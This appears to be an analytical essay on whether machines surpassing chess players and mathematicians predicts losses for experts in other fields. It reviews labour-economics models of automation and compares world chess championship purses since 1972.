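# Do the losses of chess professionals and mathematicians show what automation does to expert work?

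## The claim, and the terms needed to test it

In chess and mathematics, machines now outperform people who have trained for most of their lives. A computer first beat a reigning world chess champion in a match in 1997, and in 2026 AI systems began to settle famous open problems in mathematics. Both fields are seen as pure tests of intellect, so people in other professions watch what happens to those who make a living from them. They worry that once machines outdo the experts in a field, the experts will find less paid work, the public will lose interest in them, and the work people still produce will get worse.

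In August 2026 about 40 leading mathematicians met at OpenAI's offices to discuss the future of their profession. The Washington Post's *This may be the first academic profession* (2026) expressed the worry in its headline, where "first" implies that others will follow. Drew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, gave a reason to expect that. He said AI companies chose mathematics because it is an indicator for almost any activity that takes a lot of intelligence (reported in Ukrainian in Sizov, *Математик*, 2026). The Swedish mathematician and chess master Olle Häggström also thinks other disciplines will probably go the same way, "perhaps even all" of them (*On chess and mathematics*, 2026, in a footnote). Arguments from chess to the labour market are older than this. In 2010, progress in computer chess led Kenneth Rogoff, an economist and chess grandmaster, to wonder whether AI would change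 working lives more than competition from Asia (*Artificial intelligence and globalization*, Project Syndicate).

None of these people sets out the whole argument. Assembled from its parts, it runs roughly like this:

1. In chess and in mathematics, machines came to do the experts' central task better than the experts.
2. The experts then lost paid demand, public attention and quality in their own work.
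3. The machines caused those losses.
4. Other expert fields resemble chess and mathematics in whatever produced the losses.
5. So experts in other fields should expect the same.

Dates mostly establish the machines' superiority. The argument also needs evidence that the losses happened, that machines caused them and that the two fields are typical, and it fails if any of these is false. Häggström thinks organized chess is in excellent condition, and if he is right, chess is weak support for the pessimists. The two fields may also be unlike most others. Chess has exact rules and mathematics has proofs that a reader or a program can check line by line, and few other professions seem to have either.

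### When the machines overtook the experts

In May 1997 Deep Blue, a specialized IBM computer, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov 3½–2½ over six games. Kasparov had won their first match 4–2 a year earlier, and the rematch did not quite settle whether machines were stronger, since three matches between leading players and chess programs in 2002 and 2003 were drawn. The last known human win against a top program under normal tournament conditions came in November 2005. A year later the world champion Vladimir Kramnik lost 4–2 to a program running on commercially available hardware, and by 2009 a program on a mobile phone could win a tournament with a grandmaster-level result. A comparison of chess careers before and after machines overtook humans could therefore plausibly place the dividing line anywhere within a period of about nine years.

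After that, superhuman chess became free. Anyone with a smartphone can now consult engines, programs that play or analyse a game, and players treat their evaluations as the truth about a position. Engines also kept getting better, so "overtaken by machines" has meant something different in each decade since Deep Blue. Chess players measure strength by Elo rating, a number computed from results. Only the gap between two players' ratings matters. If one player leads another by *d* points, the leader's expected score per game (a win counts 1, a draw ½) is 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)). A lead of 200 points gives about 0.76 (Ben-Moshe and Genesove, 2026, *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes*). *PAWN* (2026), a paper on how engines value the pieces, puts the original version of the free engine Stockfish at 2747 and its descendant Stockfish 18 at 3692. With a gap of 945 points,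 the old version would be expected to score less than half a point in a hundred games.

Mathematics has a much shorter record. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946. Erdős thought that, among *n* points in a plane, the maximum number of pairs exactly one unit apart could grow only slightly faster than *n*. The model found arrangements, for infinitely many values of *n*, with at least *n*^(1+δ) such pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. The Princeton mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. OpenAI called it the first prominent open problem, central to a subfield, that AI had solved autonomously. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* described the proof as the first by AI that the discipline's top journal would probably have published if humans had produced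 it alone.

On 8 September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that the equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time, a question open for roughly 90 years. The problem is one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000, and only one of them had been solved before 2026. Some 10,000 AI agents worked on the proof under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic working with its model Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 statement about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that also checks proofs. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean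 verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that both the statement and the proof were correct.

In *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, the mathematician Christina Pagel (2026) counted about three famous problems solved per year from 2015 to 2025, none with AI, and 13 in 2026, all with AI. Pagel made the count from Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems, with help from Claude. The tally is rough, and three of the 13 had not yet appeared on the Wikipedia list, but only a very large error would change the overall pattern.

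Chess therefore offers almost thirty years of evidence, and mathematics less than one. Schneier and Rafi (2026) wrote in *AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* on 28 August that AI models were nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians. The Navier–Stokes proof appeared eleven days later. Mathematicians' feelings about their work can change in an afternoon, but their pay and numbers change more slowly because universities set budgets by the year and fund doctoral students for several years. A fall in either could hardly have shown up by December 2026, even if one is coming.

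### Terms

A *task* is one piece of work, and an *occupation* is the bundle of tasks that an employer or customer hires one person to do. Finding a hidden leak is one task in a plumber's occupation, which also includes fitting the new pipe, driving to the house and writing the bill. Finding the leak is an *expert task* because it takes more skill than most of a plumber's work, while driving and billing are *inexpert tasks*.

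The same distinction limits what the events of 2026 establish. Proving a stated conjecture is one expert task within the occupation of mathematician, which also includes teaching and deciding what deserves study. Goedecke (2026), in *AI is breaking our proxies for expertise*, separates solving puzzles from generating ideas, meaning new concepts that later mathematicians find worth using, and notes that outsiders can easily recognize only the first. Almost five thousand mathematicians, including 25 Fields Medalists, have signed a similar declaration, which states that solving problems is a proxy for understanding and that AI could make the pursuit of solutions undermine understanding. Although the signatories have an obvious interest in this view, it is a fair objection to the premise, because machines that produce better proofs do not yet do the whole job.

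Economists also define automation in terms of tasks. Lecture slides from MIT (2026) describe it as the reallocation of tasks from labour to capital, which here means machines and software. *Partial automation* covers some of an occupation's tasks. For example, a dishwashing machine scrubs the dishes, but the kitchen porter still clears, carries and mops. *Full automation* covers all of them, as when a ticket barrier replaces the attendant in a car-park booth.

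*Paid demand* is how much human work of a given kind customers, employers or governments will pay for at the going price, such as the number of piano lessons that families in a town buy at $30 an hour. The *elasticity* of demand is the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by 1 percent. If a 1 percent cut in air fares brings 2 percent more bookings, the elasticity is 2. For table salt it is close to zero, because people buy about the same amount when the price falls. Elasticity matters here because machines usually make something cheaper. With an elasticity of 2, a 10 percent price cut raises bookings by about 20 percent and total spending by 8 percent (0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08). With an elasticity of 0.5, the same cut lowers total spending by more than 5 percent.

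Demand also comes in two kinds. *Instrumental demand* is demand for a result, whoever or whatever produces it. A person who needs a parcel by Friday, for example, does not mind who sorts it. *Demand for the performer* exists only because a human performs the activity. Parents at a school concert would not accept a recording by a better orchestra. Häggström classes demand for most mathematics as instrumental and demand for chess as demand for the performer.

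Comparisons over decades need figures in *real terms*, which means adjusted for inflation. If the piano teacher charged $30 in 2006 and still charges $30, and prices have risen 60 percent since, the fee now buys what $18.75 bought in 2006.

A *confounder* is another change at the same time that could explain the result. If a café loses customers in the month a rival opens opposite, but roadworks also closed the street that month, the roadworks are a confounder. Ben-Moshe and Genesove found that draws in classical tournament games rose from about 24 percent to about 28 percent around 2020. Stockfish 12, the first Stockfish to evaluate positions with a neural network, came out in September 2020, and better preparation with a better engine could well produce more draws. But the pandemic disrupted in-person chess from March 2020 to August 2021, which could have changed who played. They therefore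 compared games between the same two players, with the same colours, before and after. The rise was still about four percentage points, so a change in who played cannot account for it. They had no data on who used engines or how, so the link between the engine's release and the extra draws is inferred from timing.

### Four kinds of loss

Schneier and Rafi describe the mood around the August meeting as one in which people "fear for their jobs, their careers and the work they love". This combines four things that can change separately: income, jobs, standing and enjoyment. Income is what an expert earns, adjusted for inflation. Jobs are the number of people who can make a living from the work. Standing is how highly the public and other experts regard them, and enjoyment is whatever made them want to do the work.

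Income and jobs are the two measures people most often conflate. Autor and Thompson's *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026) compares two clerical occupations that both consisted largely of routine tasks, the kind software handles well. Accounting clerks' wages rose by 39 percent while their employment fell by 32 percent. Inventory clerks' wages fell by 13 percent while their employment grew by 175 percent. Whether computers hurt these clerks therefore depends on whether we look at wages or employment. Multiplying the two changes gives a rough figure for total pay, which fell about 5 percent for accounting clerks and more than doubled for inventory clerks. Chess may have followed the same pattern as inventory clerks, if Rogoff's account in ChessBase's *Rogoff on innovation, unemployment, inequality and dislocation* (2012) is right that second-tier players earned less from tournaments while more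 people than ever made a living from the game.

Standing can fall with no change in either, and a professor can feel that loss in full on an unchanged salary. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, declared human mathematicians "forevermore dethroned" as the planet's main provers of theorems. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) quoted the line a few weeks later.

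People can lose their enjoyment of an activity even when hardly any money was at stake. In correspondence chess, players take days or weeks over a move, and the rules let them consult engines because nobody can stop them. Häggström reports that all 126 games played to a finish in the 2022 world championship were draws, and that ten players shared the title. The tournaments continue, but in his view engines have killed the spirit of correspondence chess.

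The losses named in the original claim don't match these categories one to one. Paid demand covers both income and jobs, and public attention is one part of standing. Quality of output differs because the people who use or watch the work bear that loss, and they may not notice it.

### What would count as a general pattern

The losses would form a pattern only if the same kind of loss appeared in most fields where machines have surpassed the experts, including fields that never made the news. The losses should begin after the machines arrive and be larger where people use the machines more. They should also exceed any losses over the same years in similar occupations without such machines. A drop in tournament prizes in one field and a drop in morale in another would not be a pattern, because one can find a decline in something in almost any profession.

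The clearest evidence against the claim would be a field where machines are plainly better and buyers still pay for as much human work as before, at prices that have kept up with inflation. A decline that began before the machines arrived would also count against it. Some people predict that experts will gain. Campante (2026), in *AI being great at math makes human mathematicians more valuable, not less*, argues that somebody has to understand what an AI has found before anyone can use it, which could raise the value of experts who can.

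Hardly anyone claims that automation "always" causes such losses, and one counterexample would refute that claim. The claim that it "usually" does is harder to test, because the test requires a list of fields chosen without regard to their outcomes. Everyone includes chess and mathematics because the machines' victories there were so spectacular. Losses might also depend on some feature of a field, such as whether its demand is instrumental. The claim would then be false as a general rule but still correct about many occupations.

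## What economic theory predicts when machines take over expert tasks

In economists' models of automation, a machine that beats experts at the hardest part of their job can raise or lower their pay and increase or reduce the number employed. Most of these models deal with instrumental demand, where buyers want the work for its practical use, so they fit a mathematician proving a lemma for an engineer better than a grandmaster playing for an audience. When demand is instrumental, the outcome depends mainly on how much of the job the machine takes over, how buyers respond to a lower price, and how hard the remaining tasks are.

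### Displacement and cheaper output

Much of this work builds on the task model, which treats production as a list of tasks and determines which go to people and which to machines. When a machine takes over a task, firms need fewer people to produce the same amount. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, call this the displacement effect. But the machine also makes the product cheaper. Customers then buy more of it, people do the remaining tasks more often, and demand for labour recovers, perhaps beyond its original level.

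Automation can raise or lower the net demand for labour, but in *Automation and New Tasks* it always reduces labour's share, the part of the value produced that goes to workers. Workers do worst when the machine costs nearly as much as they did. For example, an automated phone menu that is hardly cheaper than a receptionist still displaces the receptionist, but it doesn't lower prices enough to make customers buy more. Autor and Thompson's lecture slides (2026) call this kind of automation "so-so".

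Labour can also gain when new tasks are created, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call the reinstatement effect. They concluded from US industry data that employment had grown more slowly over the previous three decades because displacement sped up, especially in manufacturing, while reinstatement weakened and productivity grew more slowly. They inferred these effects from industry totals and did not observe tasks moving between workers and machines, so the conclusion depends a good deal on their model being right.

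An example shows how displacement and cheaper output offset each other. Suppose a town's consultants write 100 market reports a month, and each report takes 10 human hours. A machine takes over 6 of those hours at negligible cost. If the price is proportional to human hours, it falls to 0.4 of its old level. If demand has a constant elasticity *e*, customers then order 0.4^(−*e*) times as many reports. Each report needs 0.4 times as many human hours, so total human hours change by a factor of 0.4 × 0.4^(−*e*), or 0.4^(1−*e*).

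| Elasticity of demand | Reports per month | Human hours per month | Change in hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the machine | 100 | 1,000 | |
| 0.5 | 158 | 632 | × 0.63 |
| 1 | 250 | 1,000 | × 1 |
| 1.5 | 395 | 1,581 | × 1.58 |

The consultants lose more than a third of their hours if the elasticity is 0.5, but their hours rise by more than half if it is 1.5, although the machine now does most of their former work. If the machine does all 10 hours, elasticity no longer matters, because human hours fall to zero however many reports the town buys.

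The early stages of automation are therefore a poor guide to the last one. If the elasticity stays at 1.5 and the machine's part of each report costs as much as half an hour of human pay, total hours rise from 1,000 to about 1,330 when each report still needs 4 human hours. They peak at about 1,720 when it needs 1 hour, then fall to about 680 when it needs six minutes and to zero when the machine does all the work. The exact figures mean little, because no real market would keep the same elasticity through such a large fall in price. But employment in an occupation can plausibly grow for years while the machines improve and then shrink quickly, and job counts from the years of growth would not show that the decline was coming.

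### Whether the machine takes the hard tasks or the easy ones

The consultants' pay surely depends on whether their remaining four hours are spent on analysis or formatting, but the arithmetic above doesn't distinguish between the two. Autor and Thompson build a theory on this difference in *Expertise* (2025). They define expertise as the ability to perform particular tasks, and they assume that a more expert worker can do everything a less expert one can, but not the reverse.

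They also assume that workers cannot divide an occupation's tasks among themselves. Whoever holds a job must do all the tasks that machines don't, and a person who cannot do one of them produces nothing in that job. Most professionals file their own travel receipts, for example, because only the traveller knows what each expense was for. The effect of automation therefore depends on which tasks machines take over. If they take over the hardest task, people who could never do it can take the job. Automating the easy tasks leaves the job as hard to enter as before, and hard tasks make up more of the work.

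In the formal model, every worker and every skilled task has a level of expertise between 0 and 1. Each occupation also contains generic tasks, which anyone can do and no machine does. Machines start with the easiest skilled tasks and work upwards. If an occupation's hardest task is at 0.6, only people at 0.6 or above can hold the job. When machines have reached 0.3, they help these workers by doing the easier tasks cheaply, which leaves the workers more time for the rest. Pay keeps rising as the machines approach 0.6. When the machines reach it, only generic tasks remain, so pay drops at once to the level of unskilled work and employment jumps as newcomers arrive. The occupation then slowly shrinks as workers move to occupations that machines have opened up more recently, where the workers produce more.

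So in this model experts earn the most just before machines make their expertise worthless. A rise in mathematicians' pay in 2027 would not show that they were safe. Much would depend on whether their hardest task is proving theorems or generating ideas. The model also allows machines to take over tasks in an order other than easiest first, which may be closer to what happened in mathematics.

The theory predicts that when machines take over an occupation's expert tasks, its pay will fall and its employment will rise relative to the rest of the economy. When machines take over its inexpert tasks, relative pay should rise and relative employment should fall. Earlier versions of the task model gave no reason to expect pay and employment to move in opposite directions.

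The two kinds of clerk from the previous section fit this well. Computers took over basic bookkeeping from accounting clerks and left them with problems that need judgement and training. Inventory clerks lost the more skilled parts of their work, such as computing prices and compiling inventories, and kept the counting, stocking and weighing.

| | Employment, 1980 | Employment, 2018 | Real hourly pay, 1980 | Real hourly pay, 2018 |
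|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Inventory clerks | 0.538 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

In 1980 inventory clerks earned $1.23 an hour more than accounting clerks, but by 2018 they earned $5.74 less. Once software handled the difficult part of the job, more people could do it, and employers no longer had to pay for a scarce skill. The number of inventory clerks nearly tripled, which looks much more like the result of a larger supply of people able to do the work than of weaker demand.

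Taxi drivers are a less clear case. In MIT Sloan's *A new look at how automation changes the value of labor*, Thompson says satellite navigation automated drivers' knowledge of the streets and led to lower wages and many more drivers. The chart in Autor and Thompson's slides supports the claim about driver numbers. Between 2000 and 2018 the number of taxi drivers and chauffeurs grew about two and a half times. But their real hourly pay rose by about 4 percent, compared with about 6 percent in other occupations, so it fell only in relative terms. Ride-hailing apps also make the effect of navigation hard to isolate, because they arrived in the same period and let many people drive without a traditional taxi licence.

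### Testing the theory on 303 occupations

Two kinds of clerk are weak evidence, because they could have been chosen to fit the theory. To test it across the US economy, Autor and Thompson measured expertise by the vocabulary in descriptions of each job's tasks, which avoided relying on anyone's opinion of the job. Specialists coin short terms for things they deal with every day, such as "elasticity" in economics, and outsiders seldom meet these terms. A task description full of rare words that occur in only a few subjects therefore probably describes expert work.

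Autor and Thompson started with an index of word frequency based on 60,000 samples of the kind of text American students read. A word scores 10 × (log₁₀ *U* + 4), where *U* is its frequency, adjusted for how widely it is spread across subjects. "Color" scores 61.0 and "luminance" 30.5, so "luminance" is roughly a thousand times rarer. They subtracted each score from 100 so that rarer words count as more expert, then averaged over the words in each task and the tasks in each occupation. They also adjusted the scores with a list of 3,000 words that fourth-graders know, because some simple words, such as "mop," are rare in print.

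Across all 303 occupations, the expertise scores predict wages. An occupation that scored one standard deviation higher than another paid about 18 percent more in 1980 and about 36 percent more in 2018, and a good part of the difference remained after Autor and Thompson allowed for workers' education. Some of the scores are odd, though. In the slides, singing a cappella scores 11.25 and monitoring the arrival and departure of aircraft scores 4.15. Among managers, higher scores go with lower pay, apparently because descriptions of executive work are so vague.

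Next, Autor and Thompson compared what people did in each occupation in 1977 and in 2018, using two US government catalogues of job tasks. Because the catalogues rarely describe a task in the same words, they used an OpenAI model to turn each description into a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning, and counted two tasks as the same if their lists were close enough. They set the threshold after checking 600 proposed matches by hand. They counted 1977 tasks without a match as having disappeared and 2018 tasks without a match as new. File clerks, for example, no longer operate a keypunch and now enter data into computers. About two thirds of the tasks that disappeared were routine, and about three quarters of the new ones involved abstract work.

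The results matched the theory's predictions. A rise of one standard deviation in an occupation's expertise was associated with about 18 percent higher wages. Few occupations changed nearly that much, so 0.1 of a standard deviation is a more realistic unit, and a rise of that size was associated with about 5 percent lower employment over a decade. The wage increase was similar whether expertise rose because easy tasks disappeared or because hard ones appeared. The evidence on employment comes mostly from tasks that disappeared, and the estimates for new tasks are too imprecise to show much.

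The number of tasks had a separate effect. Occupations whose task lists grew by 10 percent had about 14 percent higher employment and 3 percent higher wages. An occupation can therefore gain jobs either because employers want more work done or because more people are able to do it, but pay also rises only in the first case.

Such a correlation could have other causes, so Autor and Thompson also ran a test meant to isolate the effect of automation. Computers were good at routine tasks in every occupation, but these had been the expert tasks in some occupations and the inexpert ones in others. For each occupation, they calculated how its expertise would have changed if all its 1977 routine tasks had disappeared, and used the result to predict what happened afterwards. Wages rose where the calculation implied a gain in expertise and fell, relative to other occupations, where it implied a loss.

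### How far to trust these results

The test was less successful for employment. With all occupations included, the predicted change in expertise had no detectable effect on the number of jobs. The expected effect appeared only after Autor and Thompson dropped four occupations: telephone operators, office machine operators, textile machine operators, and operators of lathes and milling machines. Employment in all four had collapsed, which they attribute to both automation and international trade. They explain that these jobs violate the assumption that every occupation keeps some tasks only people can do. That is a fair reason to drop them from a test of the theory, but these four occupations are the most relevant to anyone worried about full automation, and the theory gives no reassurance about them.

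Changes in expertise also account, on their own, for only about 4 percent of the variation in occupations' wage growth and 2 percent of the variation in their employment growth. The direction of the relationship is fairly well established, but someone who knew only whether a job had become more or less expert would still predict its wage and employment growth poorly.

Autor and Thompson call saturated demand for bookkeeping a plausible alternative explanation for what happened to the accounting clerks. If firms have a more or less fixed number of accounts to keep, better software means fewer clerks, just as the consultants lost hours at an elasticity of 0.5. The model excludes this possibility by assuming that demand for every occupation has an elasticity above 1. Rising pay doesn't rule it out, because average pay goes up without any raises if firms let the least skilled clerks go first.

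The same problem affects the occupations where pay fell. Average pay can fall because experienced people earn less or because lower-paid newcomers have joined them. Autor and Thompson tried to separate these effects and found signs of both, but their data were not precise enough to show how much each contributed, which is a large gap for an expert wondering about her own income.

### Different people in the same occupation

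Lukas Freund and Lukas Mann's paper *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI* (2025) tries to fill that gap with a model of individual workers. The two economists keep the assumption that tasks come in bundles but drop the ladder of expertise. In their model, a person can be excellent at one task and mediocre at another in the same job.

Suppose two clerks each divide the day evenly between processing records and dealing with clients. The first clerk's work is worth $40 an hour on records and $20 on clients, and the second's is the reverse, so each averages $30. Then software takes over the records, and both spend the whole day with clients. The first clerk's work is now worth $20 an hour and the second's $40. The two have the same occupation and the same exposure to automation, and the average across them is still $30.

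Nobody observes how good each worker is at each task, so Freund and Mann estimated it from people's pay in different jobs. If someone has worked as both a software engineer and an economist, her pay in the first job indicates how well she codes, and her pay in the second then indicates how well she writes. They applied this reasoning to a long-running US survey of people's working lives. They also sorted about 19,000 job tasks into 38 groups and had a language model estimate how much time each occupation spends on each group. One group takes more than half the time in only 2 percent of occupations, so few workers are left without other tasks when a machine takes one over.

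They then simulated what happens when language models take over information processing. In office and administrative jobs, people who had chosen the work because they were good with records leave for their next-best occupation and lose a lot of pay. Colleagues who are better with customers or at coordination stay and earn more. The largest gains go to newcomers who had avoided these jobs because they were poor at the task that software now does. Average pay in the most exposed occupations rises, and much of the increase comes from the change in who works there.

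These are projections from a model, and nobody has yet observed most of what they describe. If they are right, average pay is hard to interpret, because it could rise in an occupation whose most accomplished members had lost badly. Those members are often known for excelling at the task the machine takes over. Among mathematicians, the model implies that a gifted problem-solver who dislikes teaching would fare worse than a good teacher with a modest research record.

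### The top performers and the second tier

Technology can also widen the pay gap between experts of almost equal ability. The economist Sherwin Rosen explained this in a 1981 paper on superstars, which Clement (2002) summarizes for general readers in *Perfectly Competitive Superstars*. The explanation requires lesser talent to be a poor substitute for greater talent, so that several mediocre concerts don't make up for missing a great one. It also requires that one performer can serve a very large audience at little extra cost.

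Before the phonograph, a town's best singer might have been the best its people would ever hear. Recordings let them hear Enrico Caruso. If his record costs about the same as the local tenor's, nearly everyone will buy Caruso's, even if they only slightly prefer it. Caruso earns a fortune, and the tenor loses his audience even though he sings as well as he ever did.

Clement also describes an extension of the idea by Michele Boldrin and David Levine, who found that cheaper copying at first raises pay for all performers, including the second tier, because it widens the market for all of them. As copying gets even cheaper, the weaker performers drop out, and eventually the best one takes the whole market.

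Adler, in *Stardom and Talent*, disputes that talent explains why stars earn so much. He objects that Rosen's stars get rich only if their lead is the right size. If several artists are equally good, competition pushes the price down to cost, and whoever wins the market earns no more than she would in another job. Adler thinks many artists have enough talent to be stars, and that differences in talent don't determine which few become stars. If so, people may end up in the second tier more because of luck than ability.

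In this theory, a machine can either carry a human performance to more people, as the phonograph did and online broadcasts do now, or supply the result itself. The first helps the leading humans and may hurt the rest, so unequal earnings in chess could owe more to the internet than to engines. In the second case, if customers care only about the result, a program that does better work than any human and costs next to nothing to copy meets both of Rosen's conditions. The theory then predicts that even the best human experts will lose customers to the machine, as lesser performers lose them to a star.

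### When machines can do nearly everything

All these models leave something for people to do. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) instead assumes that computers will eventually be able to do all economically valuable work, given enough computing power, and that computing power will keep growing without bound. But a task that can be automated may not be worth automating, because the same computers might produce more doing something else.

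The model divides work into bottleneck work and supplementary work. The economy cannot keep growing without more bottleneck work, whose price rises without limit if its supply does not grow too. Restrepo's possible examples include energy, logistics and scientific progress. Growth can continue without any increase in supplementary work, such as crafts, hospitality or literature. In the long run, machines take on all the bottleneck work, though people may still work alongside them. Some supplementary work may stay entirely human.

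A worker's pay then depends on the cost of the computing needed to replace her. If a machine needs $3,000 worth of computing to produce a proof that takes a mathematician a month, nobody has reason to pay the mathematician more than $3,000 for it. Her pay doesn't fall to zero, because her work frees computers for other uses. Computing costs money, and the agents that produced the Navier–Stokes proof must have cost something to run. The same limit applies to work that machines could do but people still do. If those people charged more than the computing would cost, machines would replace them.

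In Restrepo's model, workers' share of national income falls towards zero, even though their total wages never fall below what they were before. The share shrinks because computing power keeps growing while the number of people does not. He cites estimates that a human brain performs up to 10^18 operations a second, or about 10^28 for everyone alive, and that the economy's computers might one day perform 10^54.

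The argument about total wages uses a thought experiment in which a small group of workers, typical of the whole workforce, moves to a zone without the new machines and works as people did before. They would produce as much as they used to earn. If that were more than they now earn outside, moving them would increase the economy's output, but in a competitive market someone would already have taken advantage of that gain. Wages outside must therefore be at least as high as the old ones. Restrepo acknowledges that this fails if people and machines compete for some other scarce input, such as land. The argument also covers only total wages, so one profession can lose heavily even if workers as a whole gain.

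How suddenly a skill loses value depends on what holds automation back. If computing power is scarce, machines take over tasks gradually and wages change smoothly. If the obstacle is not knowing how to automate a task, the change comes when somebody finds out how. Once machines can do the last task a skill was useful for, the extra pay workers earned because the skill was scarce disappears at once. Autor and Thompson's model has a similar sudden drop, although the two models have little else in common.

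This model probably implies different outcomes for chess and mathematics. Restrepo lists advancing science among his possible bottlenecks, so machines would do the mathematics that science needs. He expects live performance and entertainment may stay with people, because they matter little for growth and would take a lot of computing to replicate. The computing requirement seems to be the wrong explanation for chess, since a phone can outplay the world champion. The model treats a preference for humans as an extra computing requirement that a good enough machine could always meet, but parents at a school concert want to hear their own children, however well a machine can play.

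Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, praise Restrepo for defining general AI in economic terms and find his predictions striking. Some press coverage made the predictions sound firmer than they are. Fortune (2026) reported in April that he argued most human work won't be automated because it isn't important enough. But Restrepo wrote that much of today's work "may never be automated", and he called this an intriguing possibility.

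### The predictions side by side

| Model | Jobs | Pay | Inequality among experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task model, Acemoglu and Restrepo | Up or down with partial automation, depending on how much more buyers want at a lower price; none left under full automation | Up or down; labour's share of the value always falls | No prediction in the simple version above |
| Autor and Thompson, machines take expert tasks | Up, relative to other occupations | Down, relative to other occupations | Experienced workers lose their advantage over newcomers |
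| Autor and Thompson, machines take inexpert tasks | Down, relative to other occupations | Up, relative to other occupations | Those who qualify pull further ahead of those who don't |
| Rosen's superstar model | Fewer people can make a living once copying is cheap enough | Up at the top, down in the second tier | Rises sharply |
| Freund and Mann | Specialists in the automated task leave and others move in | Down for those who leave, up for many who stay or join | Depends on what each person is good at |
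| Restrepo | People can still work, but growth no longer needs them | Total wages at least as high as before, with a ceiling set by computing costs | May rise sharply if automation comes in jumps |

The original claim, that demand for experts' paid work falls once machines outdo them, matches some of these cells and contradicts others. The claim fits best where machines take over a whole occupation that people value only for its results. For partial automation, the models predict gains about as often as losses, and pay often rises while jobs fall, or the reverse.

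None of the models covers workers' standing or enjoyment, or whether the work that people still do gets better or worse. Most of them take expertise as given, so explaining where the next generation of experts will come from requires a different kind of model. The models also assume that employers pay for what a worker adds to output. A university that hires mathematicians out of a fixed budget, partly to teach and partly for prestige, may not change its hiring much when the price of a proof changes.

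## Earnings of chess and Go professionals since machines overtook them

Kenneth Rogoff, the economist and grandmaster, wrote in a 2012 ChessBase article that soon after Deep Blue's win in 1997, potential sponsors balked at paying millions for a championship between humans, because the computer seemed to be the real champion. He reported that by 2012 the top few players still earned a very good living, but less than at the peak, and second-tier players earned much less from tournaments and exhibitions, in real terms, than they had in the 1970s. Yet more people than ever made a living from chess. Only a few hundred could do so before Deep Blue, but by then thousands earned good money teaching children.

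Rogoff, who had once ranked 40th in the world, based most of this on what he had seen himself. He reported that good teachers in many US cities charged $100 to $150 an hour, and that Armenia and Moldova had passed laws to put chess in schools. He also knew a grandmaster who had vowed never to teach children "how horsey moves" but now earned more from teaching them than he ever had from tournaments. Rogoff gave no prize figures and no source for the number of professionals, and he admitted that he had vastly oversimplified.

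By 2023, Rogoff was more cheerful. In an interview quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Ken Rogoff on chess and AI*, he said that AI had made chess more interesting because players now try positions that people used to dismiss as boring. He said that humans had adjusted and "it's been very good". He was talking about the game, not players' earnings, so these remarks don't replace the earlier account. He also said engines had not led to more draws, which is hard to reconcile with the rise that Ben-Moshe and Genesove found around 2020.

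### World championship purses

Title matches are the easiest part of Rogoff's account to check, because most of their prize funds are public. *How Much Money Do World Chess Champions Make?* (Pete, 2014), published on Chess.com, lists selected purses up to 2014, and *Who Is The Biggest Prizewinner In Chess History?* (Green) has a fuller record up to 2022. The 2024 figure comes from *Prize money for international Chess not overly extravagant* (Stabroek News, 2025) and the 2026 figure from the company World Chess. The last column adjusts for inflation using annual averages of the US consumer price index and assumes prices rose about 3 percent a year after 2024.

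| Year | Match | Purse at the time | In 2022 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | Fischer–Spassky | $250,000 | $1.8 million |
| 1978 | Karpov–Korchnoi | $560,000 | $2.5 million |
| 1990 | Kasparov–Karpov | $3 million | $6.7 million |
| 1993 | Kasparov–Short | about $2.5 million | about $5.1 million |
| 1995 | Kasparov–Anand | $1.5 million | $2.9 million |
| 2000 | Kasparov–Kramnik | $2 million | $3.4 million |
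| 2006 | Kramnik–Topalov | $1 million | $1.5 million |
| 2008 | Anand–Kramnik | $1.9 million | $2.6 million |
| 2010 | Anand–Topalov | $2.5–2.8 million | $3.3–3.8 million |
| 2012 | Anand–Gelfand | $2.55 million | $3.3 million |
| 2013 | Carlsen–Anand | $2.5 million | $3.1 million |
| 2014 | Carlsen–Anand | $1.25 million | $1.5 million |
| 2024 | Gukesh–Ding | $2.5 million | $2.3 million |
| 2026 | Gukesh–Sindarov | $2.5 million | $2.2 million |

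The range for 2010 comes from two different conversions from euros. Estimates for 1990 also vary. *The Economics of World Chess Championship in history* puts that year's purse at $6.38 million in 2022 dollars, while Chessdom's *Bobby Fischer's unparalleled achievement* puts it at $5.7 million without naming a base year.

Rogoff is right that the top players' purse has fallen from its peak. In real terms, the 2026 match is worth about a third of the 1990 match. But the dates don't fit his explanation, because the purse had already fallen by more than half by 1995, two years before Deep Blue won. In 2000, Kasparov and Kramnik played for more than Kasparov and Anand had in 1995. In 1999, the international chess federation, FIDE, put up $3 million for a 100-player championship in Las Vegas, the largest tournament fund in Green's record. If some sponsors balked after 1997, others must have replaced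 them.

The purse was at its lowest in 2006. Later that year, Kramnik lost to a commercial program, which left little doubt that machines were stronger. The next four purses in the table are all higher.

Using the 1990 match as the baseline also exaggerates the decline in purses. Kasparov and Karpov had played each other every year from 1984 to 1987, and Green thinks the three-year wait that followed produced a rush of sponsors. The 2026 purse is only about a tenth lower than the 1978 purse, and about a quarter higher than the one Fischer and Spassky shared in 1972. Single purses also depend a lot on who bids. Carlsen and Anand played for $2.5 million in 2013 and for half as much a year later, and engines didn't change enough in between to explain the drop.

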